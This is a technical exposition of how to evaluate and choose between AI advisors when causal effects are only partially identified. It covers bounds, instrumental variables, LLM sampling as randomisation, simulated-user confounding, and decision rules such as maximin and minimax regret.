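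Koch and colleagues also applied the roulette numbers to a bail decision. In their example, 5/6 of arrestees would not reoffend if released and 6/7 would not reoffend on bail. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents reoffending by about 14% of arrestees and causes it in about 12%. A judge who thinks it worse for the state to cause harm than to fail to prevent it could reasonably prefer release, although bail leads to slightly less reoffending. Koch and colleagues also object that Gelman and Mikhaeil's repair is ambiguous, because two formulas that agree whenever outcomes are certain can lead to opposite recommendations when probabilities replace the outcomes.

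The reply shows that someone can hold these preferences without contradicting themselves, but not that data can determine which option they favour. In the courtroom example, the answer depends on how many people bail causes to reoffend. Let that share be k. The share it prevents from reoffending must be k + 1/42, because the two rates differ by 1/42. If preventing reoffending counts for half as much as causing it, the value of bail compared with release is

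0.5 × (k + 1/42) − k = 1/84 − k/2.

The two rates allow any k from 0 to 1/7, so this value could be anywhere from −5/84 to +1/84. Even a trial of unlimited size that assigned bail at random would give only this interval, which includes zero.

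## What does randomising the advice settle?

Randomising advice shows the effect of giving it, apart from sampling error. The value of following the advice usually remains uncertain, because people still decide whether to follow it.

Suppose the company recruits a new group of people who all have the same recorded context. For each person, it flips a coin to decide whether the system recommends surgery or glasses.

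| Action and outcome | Told surgery | Told glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Had surgery, satisfied | 56% | 15% |
| Had surgery, dissatisfied | 14% | 5% |
| Kept glasses, satisfied | 15% | 50% |
| Kept glasses, dissatisfied | 15% | 30% |
| All satisfied | 71% | 65% |

The coin makes the two groups alike on average, even in unrecorded traits such as temperament, so the rise of 6 percentage points in satisfaction is due to changing the advice from glasses to surgery. The company could compare Advisors 1 and 2 in the same way by randomly assigning each person to one of them, as the bail trial randomly chose which cases came with a score.

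### Bounds on the effect of surgery

The effect of surgery itself is harder to determine, because 30% of those told to have it kept their glasses and 20% of those told to keep their glasses had surgery. Let Z be the advice that the coin selects. For each action d, the worst-case bounds from both groups must hold at once:

max over z of P(Y = 1, D = d | Z = z) ≤ E[Y(d)] ≤ min over z of [P(Y = 1, D = d | Z = z) + P(D ≠ d | Z = z)].

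In the group told to have surgery, between 56% and 86% would be satisfied if everyone had it. In the other group, the range is 15% to 95%. Because the coin decided who got which advice, the share is the same in both groups, so it must lie in both intervals, which leaves 56% to 86%. For glasses, the two intervals are 15% to 85% and 50% to 70%, which leaves 50% to 70%. The effect of surgery is therefore between 56 − 70 = −14 points and 86 − 50 = +36 points. Manski derived bounds of this kind in 1990. Either group alone would give an interval for the effect 100 points wide. Randomising halves that width, but the interval still includes zero.

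We can see where the remaining uncertainty comes from if we assume that nobody does the opposite of what they are told. Then 20% of people would have surgery whatever the advice, 30% would keep their glasses regardless, and the other 50% would follow the advice. If we subtract the people who ignore the advice, we find that of the 50 in every 100 trial participants who follow it, 41 would be satisfied with surgery and 35 with glasses. Surgery therefore raises satisfaction in this group by 6 out of 50, or 12 percentage points. Econometricians call this a local average treatment effect.

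For the other half of the group, the trial data include only one of the two outcomes. People who always have surgery could contribute anything from −5 to +15 points to the overall effect, and people who always keep their glasses could contribute −15 to +15. Adding the known 6 points gives −14 to +36 again. The interval's width in points equals the percentage of people whose choice the advice does not change, so if advice changed 90% of choices, the interval would be only 10 points wide.

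Levis, Bonvini and colleagues note in *Covariate-assisted bounds on causal effects with instrumental variables* that estimating the average effect for everyone as a single number requires strong assumptions that nobody can test. One such assumption is that surgery helps everyone as much as it helps the people who follow whatever advice they get.

*Universal Formulas for Treatment Effects from Noncompliance Data* (Balke and Pearl, 1996) gives the narrowest possible bounds for trials with random assignment and imperfect compliance. These bounds match Manski's here, but they can be narrower when some people do the opposite of what they are told. Suppose half of those told to have surgery have it and are satisfied, while the other half keep their glasses and are dissatisfied. Among those told to keep their glasses, half have surgery anyway, and nobody in this group is satisfied. Under Manski's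 bounds, the effect of surgery is between 0 and +50 points.

But the two groups together imply that surgery would satisfy exactly half of all people. In the first group, the people whom surgery would not satisfy kept their glasses, and in the second, those whom it would satisfy kept theirs. Both were dissatisfied, so glasses would satisfy nobody, and the effect of surgery is exactly +50.

### When advice does more than change the choice

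These bounds use the advice as an instrument. The coin makes the advice unrelated to hidden factors, and the table shows that the advice changes what people do. The bounds also require exclusion, meaning that the advice affects satisfaction only through the choice of treatment.

Advice can easily violate the assumption that it affects outcomes only through the treatment people choose. Someone who has surgery after the system recommended it may feel reassured, while someone who has it against the system's advice may worry whenever their vision blurs in the evening. The advice can also contain useful information, such as how to treat dry eyes, that helps people whichever treatment they choose. In a drug trial, a placebo can hide which treatment a patient is getting, but people have to read advice to use it.

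If the advice can change average satisfaction by up to 5 points even when the treatment stays the same, the effect of surgery among people told to have it is between −19 and +41 points. With no limit on this direct effect, data from the group told to keep their glasses no longer narrow the interval, which becomes −29 to +71. The 6-point effect of changing the advice remains valid in every case, because it includes the effects of any reassurance and information that the advice gives.

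The data can sometimes show that the advice affects satisfaction directly. If the two groups' intervals for the same treatment did not overlap, a direct effect would be the only explanation besides chance, because the coin flip rules out other systematic differences between the groups. The intervals overlap here, but they would also overlap if the advice gave patients plenty of reassurance.

### A trial in a hospital

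In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) randomised access to a medical chatbot before outpatient visits at a public hospital in Sichuan, China. Patients with access used it before 998 of 5,828 visits (17.1%). The chatbot usually warned about medicines, but in 94.5% of the replies that mentioned diagnostic tests, it recommended them without any caution.

| Outcome | Rate without access | Effect of offering access (points) | Effect on those who used it (points) |
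|---|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | 87% | −4.6 | −27 |
| Any diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 | +16 |

The first effect is the value of giving access, measured by what doctors did. The second is the effect of using the chatbot, calculated by dividing the first effect by the uptake of 17.1%. This calculation works because patients without access could not use the chatbot, and because an unopened link probably changed nothing. The second effect applies only to the kinds of people who used the chatbot, who were more often young, male, employed and visiting for the first time. With no further assumptions, the interval for the effect of everyone using it would be about 83 percentage points wide, because the trial cannot show how the chatbot would have affected the other 83% of visits.

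The trial also shows how exclusion can fail. Patients with access were 1.2 points less likely to return within two weeks, although this result was only marginally significant. The random offer alone can't show whether fewer prescriptions lead to fewer return visits, because the chatbot also increased testing, and patients with access said they were less likely to follow their doctor's advice. Either change could have affected return visits.

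Chen and colleagues do not say whether patients were better off overall, because some of the missing prescriptions may have been useful and some of the extra tests may not have been. To check whether the chatbot affected other patients, they randomly chose which doctors would see any patients with access to it. Patients without access received similar care from both groups of doctors.

Uptake can also depend on how a system presents its advice and how long people have used it. In *Tailored to you* (2026), two personalised versions of a chatbot had lower advice uptake in the first session than a control version, by 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations. Uptake rose over later sessions in every group. A trial of first-time users may therefore give a poor estimate of the same advice's effect a year later.

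### A language model's sampling as a coin

A company may already have something like a randomised trial in its logs, because a language model's advice can vary between runs on the same prompt. A user's hidden traits can affect the answer only through the prompt. If the company has logged the full prompt, including earlier messages, retrieved documents and hidden instructions, the variation that remains after accounting for it is random. Users' choice of model doesn't offer the same assurance, because people may choose a model for reasons that also affect their satisfaction.

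Most real prompts are unique, so an analyst can rarely compare two people who wrote the same one. In *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) propose logging a second answer that the model could have given, along with the relative probability of the two answers, so that each conversation becomes a "micro experiment" on one person.

For example, suppose half of all users write prompts that sound keen on surgery. The model recommends surgery to them in 90% of runs, and to everyone else in 10%. The keen users end up satisfied 90% of the time and the others 50%, whatever advice they get. Satisfaction is then 86% among people told to have surgery and 54% among people told to keep their glasses, and the whole 32-point gap comes from differences between users.

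Now suppose the company generates a second answer from each prompt and keeps only the cases in which the two answers disagree. They disagree for 18% of keen users and 18% of the others. Since both answers are independent draws from the same model, the user was equally likely to see either one. Keen users therefore make up half of the group that saw the surgery answer and half of the group that saw the glasses answer. Satisfaction is 70% in both groups, so the gap correctly disappears.

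An analyst can also use all the prompts, weighting each person by one over the probability of the kind of advice they saw. If that probability is unknown, the analyst can rerun the prompt until the same kind of advice has come up five times, then use the number of runs divided by five as the weight. Athey and colleagues show that this weight is right on average, and suggest using between five and ten matches.

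Replays have to use the same model version, prompt and sampling settings as the original conversation, which is impossible if the developer has withdrawn the model. An analyst can check the match by comparing the replays with the log: among conversations where about 70% of replays recommend surgery, about 70% of the logged answers should too. Users can also undo the randomisation by asking again until they get an answer they like, so the analyst should use the first answer.

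This method provides little information about prompts that almost always lead to the same advice. It also measures the effect of answers that recommend surgery as the model writes them, so if those answers tend to sound more confident, the measured effect includes the effect of that confidence. Because users still choose their treatment, the sampling identifies only the value of giving the advice. To bound the value of following it, the analyst has to use the sampling as an instrument and apply the earlier bounds.

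### Combining logs, a small experiment and replay

*The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) studies how to compare language models when users choose which one to use. It combines a large log of those choices, a small experiment that assigns models at random, and a simulator that reruns a stored prompt through any model.

Let r(x, m) be the average outcome in the experiment when the context is x and the model's text is m. The value of model k in context x is then

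q(x, k) = E[r(x, M)],

where M is the text that the simulator produces by running model k on x. Averaging over contexts gives the model's overall value. Suppose that, for one prompt, the experiment finds 71% satisfaction after a recommendation of surgery and 65% after a recommendation of glasses. A model that recommends surgery in 70% of runs has a value of 0.7 × 71 + 0.3 × 65 = 69.2%. One that recommends it in 60% of runs has a value of 68.6%.

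The proof starts from the random assignment of models, which makes hidden factors unrelated to which model is used. If the text depends only on the context, the model and chance, hidden factors are also unrelated to the text, so the score r(x, m) is free of confounding. If the model affects the outcome only through its text, that score is the same whichever model wrote the text. The simulator then shows how often each model would write each text.

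This requires the simulator to reproduce what the models would write, and the experiment to cover those texts. People must also respond to a text in the experiment as they would in normal use. To estimate the overall value, the experiment must have the same mix of contexts as the population of interest. The assumption that only the text matters is another exclusion assumption, and it could fail if users see the model's name and trust well-known models more.

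The proof does not use the log. The theorem covers only the models in the experiment, and a large enough experiment could measure their average outcomes directly, without the simulator. The simulator can use an outcome after one model's text to help score similar texts from the other models, which is useful when the experiment is small. The log can also reduce the random error in those scores, but may add bias.

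Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways of estimating the scores. In one test, each method recommended one of 20 summarisation systems for each news article, using 48 articles and a language model's ratings of the summaries. Regret is how much worse the recommended system's summary was than the best available one.

| Method | How it uses the data | Average rank (of 6) | Regret above the best method |
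|---|---|---|---|
| CVCI | Pools the log and the experiment, with weights chosen by cross-validation | 2.04 | 4.8% |
| OBS-Only | Uses only the log | 2.83 | 7.9% |
| EXP-Only | Uses only the experiment | 2.90 | 8.8% |
| Grounded | Fits the log, then corrects it with the experiment | 3.21 | 7.9% |
| CVCI-Residual | Fits the log, then pools both sources to estimate a correction | 4.40 | 24.0% |
| Representation-EXP | Learns a simpler description of the texts from the log, then scores it with the experiment | 5.62 | 77.6% |

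Averaged over 48 settings, the leading methods had similar regret. With 2,000 logged records and 20 randomised ones, regret was 0.0128 for CVCI and 0.0170 for the experiment alone. With 200 randomised records, the experiment alone did slightly better, at 0.0121 against 0.0128. In a separate simulation with 20,000 logged records and 100 randomised ones, the experiment alone was best at five of the six levels of confounding.

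The ranking of the methods also depended on how outputs were scored. When the researchers changed the scoring so that only excellent summaries scored well, regret rose from 0.0126 to 0.0423 for CVCI and from 0.0147 to 0.0376 for the experiment alone, which put the experiment alone ahead. In a second test, on fixing software bugs, Representation-EXP did well when the reward mostly reflected features such as the size of the change, but fell behind when more than about a quarter of the adjustable weight was on whether the fix worked. In the summarisation test, Representation-EXP estimated the systems' average values most accurately but was the worst at choosing a system for each article.

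The log alone came second, which is only weak evidence that confounded logs are safe. The texts and ratings were real, but the researchers created the confounding by simulating how four types of user choose a system. Hidden factors in a real log could be much stronger. Jin and Syrgkanis recommend confirming any deployment decision with a live randomised evaluation.

The theorem also does not cover conversations with several turns. A user's replies depend on hidden factors and affect the model's next message, so the text no longer depends only on the recorded context, the model and chance. The simulator also cannot supply a user's answer to a question that appears only in the new model's output.

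### Experiments on simulated users

A developer could ask another language model to play the user and supply the missing answer, using the same simulated person in both arms of an experiment. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows that such experiments can still be confounded, because the simulated person may change with the treatment.

Suppose a language model plays a user described only as a 30-year-old man. If a health coach talks to him in technical detail about training, the model may play a serious athlete. If the coach speaks in general terms, it may play someone less active. The two conversations then involve different users, which may explain any difference in satisfaction. A simulated patient could also turn into someone who hates glasses after an advisor recommends surgery. Models learn this pattern from their training data, because people with different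 traits tend to have different conversations.

Lin and colleagues tested for this using traits that a treatment cannot change in a real person. In one experiment, an AI agent discussed a film either positively or negatively, and the researchers then asked the simulated user about their race, citizenship and politics. Across six models and three settings, the answers often differed between treatments, although two models showed very little difference in the film setting.

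Adding details to the description often reduced the problem, but general details such as income and education sometimes made it worse at first. Details related to the treatment and outcome helped more. The estimated treatment effects also changed as the researchers added details and then levelled off, which suggests that the first estimates were biased. The estimates may still be biased after levelling off, so developers who train advisors on simulated outcomes face the same risk.

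### More data or a different kind of data?

A company with an inconclusive interval has to decide whether to wait for more records or pay for an experiment. To help with that decision, Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition*, calculate the interval for the effect under every distribution that could plausibly have produced the sample. Values that appear in all of these intervals will probably remain possible however many more records of the same kind arrive, but more records might rule out values that appear in only some of them.

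If all the intervals are above zero, the company can choose the better action. If the values common to all the intervals include both positive and negative numbers, more of the same data will probably not help, so the company should record something new, such as an instrument. In other cases, Rahman and colleagues suggest collecting more records, because this is usually easier.

If the surgery trial had 1,000 people in each group, sampling error would put the lower end of the interval for surgery's effect between about −18 and −10 points, and the upper end between +32 and +40. Every value from −10 to +32 would remain possible, so recruiting more people would probably not show whether surgery helps on average. To find out, the company would need advice that changes more people's choices, or a further assumption.

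This calculation is unnecessary for an ordinary log with no assumptions about hidden factors, because the interval for a comparison always includes zero. It is more useful once the analyst adds assumptions. With Λ = 1.5, Advisor 1's lead in the disputed cases was between +10 and +38 points before allowing for sampling error. An analyst who accepts that limit would need more than 100 disputed cases to rule out zero.

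Rahman and colleagues tried the method on records of 92,000 families to see how having more than two children affects whether mothers work. With all the records and no instrument, the range of effects that more data could not rule out was −57 to +36 points. Their instrument was whether the first two children were the same sex, because parents are more likely to have a third child if they are. With this instrument and only 2,000 records, the range shrank to −33 to +22. Adding the instrument therefore narrowed the range more than adding 90,000 records did, although the range still included zero.

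The method needs a correct diagram of which variables affect which, and it handles only variables with a limited set of values. It also relies on neural networks to search for the ends of each interval, so a poor search could lead to the wrong advice about what data to collect. In the worst case, the amount of searching grows exponentially with the number of variables.

### What randomising costs

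Experiments that override users' choice of model tend to be small because they are, as Jin and Syrgkanis describe them, costly and disruptive. A company comparing two similar advisors can run a much smaller trial if it randomises only the cases where they disagree. Suppose they disagree in a tenth of cases, and changing the advice in those cases alters satisfaction by 6 points. The difference across all cases is then only 0.6 points. A trial of all cases would need about 176,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A trial of only the disputed cases would need about 1,900 people, whom the company could find among 19,000 users. The smaller trial would miss any effect that an advisor's overall pattern of advice has on how much people trust it.

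Some people in a trial will get advice that turns out to be worse. This is easiest to justify when nobody knows which advice is better, and an interval that includes zero under credible assumptions is evidence that nobody does. It is much harder to justify when one option is known to be dangerous for a particular patient. The hospital trial had approval from an ethics board, and the chatbot reminded patients that it did not replace a doctor. Even so, patients with access to it reported lower satisfaction with their visits. Giving everyone the chatbot without a trial could have had the same effect on far more people, and it would have been harder to detect without a control group.

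A model's sampling already makes its advice partly random, so analysing that advice avoids some of these problems and exposes users to no new treatment. However, the company has to store full prompts, which may contain medical details that users would not want it to keep.

A company could also narrow the interval for the value of following advice by pressing people harder to comply, since the width depends on how many ignore the advice. But pressure may affect how people feel about the result, which would violate exclusion, and it reduces their freedom to refuse. Someone who would turn down surgery because of dry eyes that the advisor never asked about could be harmed if pressed into having it.

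## How should one choose when the interval includes zero?

A company with two advisors still has to choose which one to run when the interval includes zero. In the 100 disputed cases, Advisor 1 recommends surgery and Advisor 2 recommends glasses. If hidden factors change anyone's odds of surgery by a factor of at most Λ = 3, surgery would satisfy between 55% and 81.7% of these people, and glasses between 30% and 70%. If people follow the advice, Advisor 1's lead is therefore between L = −15 and U = +51.7 percentage points.

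Decision theorists broadly agree that the first step is to drop any option if another does at least as well in every possible world and better in at least one. This step eliminates neither advisor here. Theorists have proposed several rules for choosing between the remaining options, but Manski stresses that none can show that a choice is optimal, only that it is reasonable.

The table applies the main rules to the disputed cases. Regret again means the loss compared with the best available choice.

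| Rule | Choice | Largest possible regret (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin on values | Advisor 1 | 15 |
| Keep the incumbent unless beaten, with Advisor 1 in use | Advisor 1 | 15 |
| Keep the incumbent unless beaten, with Advisor 2 in use | Advisor 2 | 51.7 |
| Minimax regret, one advisor for everyone | Advisor 1 | 15 |
| Minimax regret, splitting allowed | Advisor 1 for 77.5% of people, Advisor 2 for the rest | 11.6 |
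| Bayesian, every lead in the interval equally likely | Advisor 1 | 15 |

### Maximin and the incumbent

Under maximin, the company picks the option whose worst case is best. Advisor 1 would satisfy at least 55% of people and Advisor 2 at least 30%, so the company picks Advisor 1. Maximin makes most sense when falling below some level would be a disaster. For example, if a regulator closed any service that satisfied fewer than half of its users, only Advisor 1 would be sure to avoid closure.

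The drawback of maximin is that only the worst case counts. Suppose one advisor would satisfy between 50% and 52% of people, and another between 49% and 95%. A company using maximin would choose the first, giving up a possible gain of 45 percentage points to avoid a possible loss of 3.

The choice also depends on whether the company applies maximin to each advisor's value or to the improvement over the advisor already in use. Suppose Advisor 2 is already in use. Keeping it guarantees an improvement of zero, while switching could lose 15 points, so maximin applied to improvements favours keeping Advisor 2. Applied to values, maximin favoured Advisor 1 because glasses might satisfy only 30% of people. In any world where that happens, surgery satisfies at least 55%, so switching would gain at least 25 points. The comparison of improvements includes this gain, but its worst case comes from a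 different world, where glasses do unusually well.

Keeping the incumbent unless the whole interval favours the challenger applies maximin to improvement. Cui (2021), in *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification*, observes that most applied researchers would do this in medicine, staying with standard care until more conclusive studies arrive. One good reason is that the company has seen how people react to the incumbent, but replaying a challenger on old records cannot show how they would react to its advice. Switching also costs money, and a new treatment may have harms that the outcome does not measure.

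But this caution favors whichever option came first. With an ordinary log and no limit on hidden factors, the interval always includes zero, so a new option could never replace the existing one. In the disputed cases, a company that started with Advisor 2 would pass up a possible gain of 51.7 points to avoid a possible loss of 15.

Manski makes a similar complaint about medical trials, where researchers often keep the standard treatment unless a hypothesis test rejects it. They usually allow a 5% chance of wrongly adopting the new treatment but a 10–20% chance of wrongly rejecting it, and this asymmetry has no basis in statistical theory. The tests also don't account for how much patients lose from each error. If switching has a known cost, the company can subtract it from the challenger's value instead of requiring proof that the challenger is better.

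### Minimax regret

A company that minimises its largest possible regret weighs both errors by their size. Suppose it sends a share p of people to Advisor 1 and the rest to Advisor 2. If Advisor 1 is better, the regret comes from the people sent to Advisor 2, and is at most (1 − p)U. If Advisor 2 is better, the regret is at most p|L|. Raising p lowers the first and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

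(1 − p)U = p|L|, which gives p = U/(U − L).

In the disputed cases, p is 51.7/66.7, or 77.5%. The maximum regret is then 0.775 × 15 = 11.6 points, compared with 15 if everyone goes to Advisor 1. Cui proves that whenever the interval includes zero, this kind of split has a smaller maximum regret than treating everyone alike.

Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, suggests reading the largest regret as the most compensation the company could owe if it had to make up for every satisfied customer it lost by choosing wrongly. It could owe compensation for 15 customers per 100 under Advisor 1 alone, but for only 11.6 under the split.

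Minimax regret has its own oddities. The example below lists the percentage of people each advisor would satisfy in each of two possible worlds.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor A | 60 | 40 |
| Advisor B | 45 | 50 |
| Advisor C | 25 | 80 |

If only A and B are available and everyone must get the same one, A's largest regret is 10 and B's is 15, so the company picks A. Once C is also available, the largest regrets are 40 for A, 30 for B and 35 for C, so the company picks B. Adding C, which the company does not choose, has reversed its choice between A and B.

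### Without splitting, only the midpoint matters

If the company must use one advisor for everyone, its largest regret is |L| with Advisor 1 and U with Advisor 2. It therefore chooses Advisor 1 when U is greater than |L|, that is, when the midpoint of the interval, (L + U)/2, is above zero. The interval's width does not affect the choice. The company chooses Advisor 1 whether that advisor's lead is between −49 and +51 points or between +0.5 and +1.5, although only the first choice could be badly wrong.

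| Λ | Advisor 1's lead (points) | Midpoint | Share sent to Advisor 1 if splitting | Largest regret if splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to +45 | +22.5 | 100% | 0 |
| 3 | −15 to +51.7 | +18.3 | 77.5% | 11.6 |
| No limit | −35 to +65 | +15 | 65% | 22.8 |

The midpoint is positive in every row, so a company that does not split can choose Advisor 1 without settling on a value for Λ. But the midpoint is itself a kind of guess. With no limit on hidden factors, it counts every unseen outcome as half a satisfied person. Suppose that 90 of 100 people had surgery and 54 of them are satisfied, while all 10 who kept their glasses are satisfied. The midpoint is 59% for surgery and 55% for glasses, so the company would choose surgery, mostly because so few people kept their glasses.

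Cui describes three perspectives. A pessimist picks the option with the highest minimum value (maximin), an optimist picks the one with the highest maximum, and an "opportunist" minimises the largest possible regret. An opportunist who must pick a single option chooses as if weighting each option's best and worst values equally. All three would choose Advisor 1 in the disputed cases, since surgery has both the higher minimum and the higher maximum.

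The rules can also disagree. Cui used data on 3,010 young American men to study who should continue their education after high school in order to earn more. The instrument was whether a four-year college was nearby. For one student with an IQ score of 84, the optimist's rule recommended further education, while the other two recommended against it.

Cui also gives an example, which he calls a paradox, in which a more detailed analysis leads to a worse decision. Suppose a treatment raises the success rate by 20 points in each of two equally large groups. There is no hidden confounding, but the analyst does not know this and so computes bounds using an instrument. Cui's probabilities give the following intervals.

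| People | Interval for the effect (points) | Midpoint | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −29.8 to +30.2 | +0.2 | Treat |
| First group | −29.3 to +30.7 | +0.7 | Treat |
| Second group | −30.2 to +29.8 | −0.2 | Do not treat |

Analysing the groups separately gives the analyst the wrong answer for the second group, although pooling them gives the right answer for everyone. An ordinary analysis that ignored hidden factors would have been right for both groups.

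When the interval is 60 points wide, the sign of its midpoint can mean little. In the example, a change of half a point reverses the choice. Splitting would give the treatment to 51% of the first group and just under 50% of the second, which better reflects how little we can learn from the bounds. Cui recommends starting with a standard analysis and changing a recommendation only when the interval rules it out. But that favours the standard analysis, which hidden factors may have biased, just as the previous rule favoured the incumbent.

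### A prior over the interval

A Bayesian assigns a probability to each possible lead and chooses the advisor with the higher expected value. If every lead between −15 and +51.7 is equally likely, the expected lead is the midpoint, +18.3 points, and the Bayesian chooses Advisor 1. Any prior symmetric around the midpoint gives the same answer. Splitting people between the advisors never raises the expected value, so a Bayesian has no reason to do it for its own sake.

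This approach lets the company use what it believes about the people in the log. At Λ = 3, the lowest possible lead requires that only 25% of the people who kept their glasses would have been satisfied with surgery, compared with 75% of those who had it. It also requires that 83% of the surgery patients would have been satisfied with glasses, compared with 50% of those who kept them. Someone who finds this combination far-fetched can give it little weight, whereas under minimax regret it counts fully. Opocher mentions that minimax methods are often criticized for relying on implausible worst cases. Also, if the prior stays the same, adding a third advisor can't change a Bayesian ranking of the first two.

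The prior is hard to justify because the log fits every lead in the interval equally well, and more records of the same kind would not change that. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* objects that analysts facing missing data often have little credible basis for choosing a prior.

However, the company may not need a complete prior. Suppose only the two ends of the interval were possible. Advisor 2 would have the higher expected value only if the lower end had a probability above 77.5%. If everyone at the company puts the probability below that, they can agree on Advisor 1 even if they disagree about the exact number. This threshold equals the share that minimax regret assigns to Advisor 1, because both come from balancing a possible loss of 15 points against a possible gain of 51.7.

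### Choosing a rule before seeing the data

The company estimates the ends of the interval from a sample, though it has so far treated them as exact. A decision rule therefore has to specify what to do for every estimate that might arise. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, evaluate such rules by their average performance over repeated samples, assuming that the estimates have normally distributed errors of known size.

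Their first theorem shows that discarding dominated rules does not help, because every decision rule is admissible when the interval includes zero for some range of possible data. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every world and better in some. Tossing a coin is therefore admissible, and so is adopting a challenger only when its estimated lead is very negative.

Suppose one rule selects Advisor 1 more often than another when the true interval includes zero. It does better if Advisor 1's true lead is positive and worse if the lead is negative, and the data are consistent with both. So for one rule never to do worse than another, both must select Advisor 1 equally often for every such interval. With normal errors, this is possible only if the two rules are essentially the same. When the data do determine the lead, a classic result eliminates all rules except those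 that select Advisor 1 when its estimated lead exceeds some cutoff.

The theorem depends on the kind of sampling error. If the error could never exceed a known size, an extreme enough estimate would prove which advisor is better. Choosing that advisor when there is such proof, and tossing a coin otherwise, would then dominate always tossing a coin.

The second theorem implies that if the incumbent's value is fixed, a company using maximin ignores the data and keeps the incumbent. Any rule that sometimes adopts the challenger does worse than the incumbent in worlds where the challenger is worse, and a rule that never adopts it avoids this loss. In the earlier calculation, by contrast, the company applied maximin after seeing the log, when it knew that surgery would satisfy at least 55% of people. Before the company sees any data, both advisors might satisfy nobody. Montiel Olea and colleagues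 note that in problems like that, every rule is typically a maximin rule.

### Minimax regret with sampling error

Minimax regret is more useful, although it may not give a single answer. Let k be half the width of the interval and σ the standard error of its estimated midpoint. Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification*, summarise a result that goes back to Stoye (2012). If k is at most σ√(π/2), or about 1.25σ, the company should follow the sign of the estimated midpoint. If k is larger, it should sometimes randomise.

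Suppose the standard error is 8 points, which makes the threshold for k about 10. If the estimated interval runs from −7 to +9, k is 8, which is below the threshold, so the company should choose Advisor 1 outright. It would make the same choice if the estimated lead were +1 and sampling error were the only uncertainty. In the disputed cases at Λ = 3, k is 33.3, so the company should consider splitting.

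In *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification*, Yata (2021) explains this by imagining an opponent who knows the company's rule and picks the worst possible truth. The opponent can predict the company's choice when sampling error is small, but not when it is large. Suppose k is 33.3, the standard error is 8 and the true midpoint is +8. A company that follows the sign of its estimate will choose Advisor 1 in 84% of samples. If the true lead is at the bottom of its interval, −25.3, the expected regret is 21.3 points.

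The minimax regret rule limits expected regret to k/2, or 16.7 points, in every possible world. This limit is higher than the earlier 11.6 because it covers every interval the company might face, not just one known interval. No rule can guarantee less. If the true midpoint is zero, the lead could be +k or −k with the same data, so any rule must be wrong at least half the time in one of those cases.

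This also explains why there can be many minimax regret rules. A rule only has to choose each advisor half the time when the true midpoint is zero, and keep expected regret at or below k/2 elsewhere. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that infinitely many rules do this when the interval is wide enough, and they compare two in detail.

Yata's version is equivalent to adding random noise to the estimated midpoint and following the sign of the result. The noise raises the total standard deviation to about 0.8k. In the disputed cases, with a standard error of 8 points, this sends 76.5% of people to Advisor 1. It always sends some people to each advisor, even when the estimated interval excludes zero. For example, if that interval ran from just above zero to +67, about 9% of people would still go to Advisor 2.

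The other is the least-randomising rule. Writing m for the estimated midpoint, it sends everyone to Advisor 1 if m is above a cutoff k*, nobody if m is below −k*, and otherwise the share

(m + k*)/(2k*).

The cutoff k* is slightly smaller than k and solves k* = k[1 − 2Φ(−k*/σ)], where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. As sampling error shrinks, k* approaches k and the share approaches U/(U − L). With a standard error of 8 points, the share is already 77.5% in the disputed cases. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that, within a broad class of minimax regret rules, this rule randomises over the narrowest range of estimates. It splits people only if the estimated interval includes zero, and doesn't always split them even then.

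It also gives a different tipping point, the value of k above which the company should stop choosing one advisor outright. The usual tipping point is the value of k at which the interval reaches zero. With an estimated midpoint of +8 and a standard error of 8, the interval reaches zero when k is 8, but the company should still choose Advisor 1 outright until k exceeds 11.7. For an estimate of +16, the two tipping points are 16 and 16.8, so the difference matters mainly when the estimate is small compared with its standard error.

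For the disputed cases, both tipping points are at about Λ = 2. A company that insisted on statistical significance would have given up on Advisor 1 at about Λ = 1.2. These figures are approximate because the theory assumes k is known, and the company has to estimate it from the log. A follow-up paper, *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026), extends the approach to large samples without normal errors. If a log is so large that sampling error hardly matters, the paper recommends treating the estimated ends of the interval as exact.

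Qiu and Stoye applied the least-randomising rule to a Colombian college subsidy, to decide whether to raise the test score students need to qualify. They knew the subsidy's effect only for students near the existing cutoffs, so they assumed a limit on how quickly it could change with test scores. They tried nine combinations of this limit and the size of the increase. Under the rule, the required score would stay the same in five of them and would be raised with a probability between 6% and 24% in the other four. They call their choice of limits ad hoc, and the result depends on it.

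### Is it acceptable to randomise advice?

Qiu and Stoye describe the randomisation as "maybe controversial". Two patients with the same records could get opposite recommendations because of a coin toss, which may seem unfair to whoever does worse. Running two systems side by side can also be inconvenient. Montiel Olea and colleagues propose their least-randomising rule partly for these reasons. Banning random choices would not solve the problem, because a rule could use irrelevant details of the data in place of a coin.

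Manski defends splitting people between the two advisors as a form of diversification. Sending everyone to Advisor 1 avoids the error of choosing Advisor 2 when Advisor 1 is better, but it exposes everyone to the error of choosing Advisor 1 when Advisor 2 is better. A split makes both errors possible but limits the size of each, much as an investor limits losses by holding several assets.

This argument works if the company splits people into groups, but not if it tosses one coin for everybody. Yata shows that the share gives the same expected regret whether it is read as a probability or as a fraction of people, but the actual losses can be very different. Splitting people limits the average loss to 11.6 points, while a single coin toss has a 22.5% chance of sending everyone to Advisor 2, and the loss could then be 51.7 points.

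Each patient also gets only one recommendation, so the diversification mainly benefits the company or a public health system. A patient who thinks surgery is the better bet has little reason to want a 22.5% chance of hearing the opposite. The case for splitting is stronger when the people affected know that the evidence is inconclusive and that chance will determine their advice, and weaker when an advisor presents the result of a coin toss as its considered judgement.

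Splitting also produces experimental data, because randomly assigning people in the disputed cases amounts to the kind of trial described earlier. If the company instead keeps one advisor for everyone, its next log will have the same problem as the last. Cui suggests using a random split as the starting point for an algorithm that adjusts its choices as results come in.

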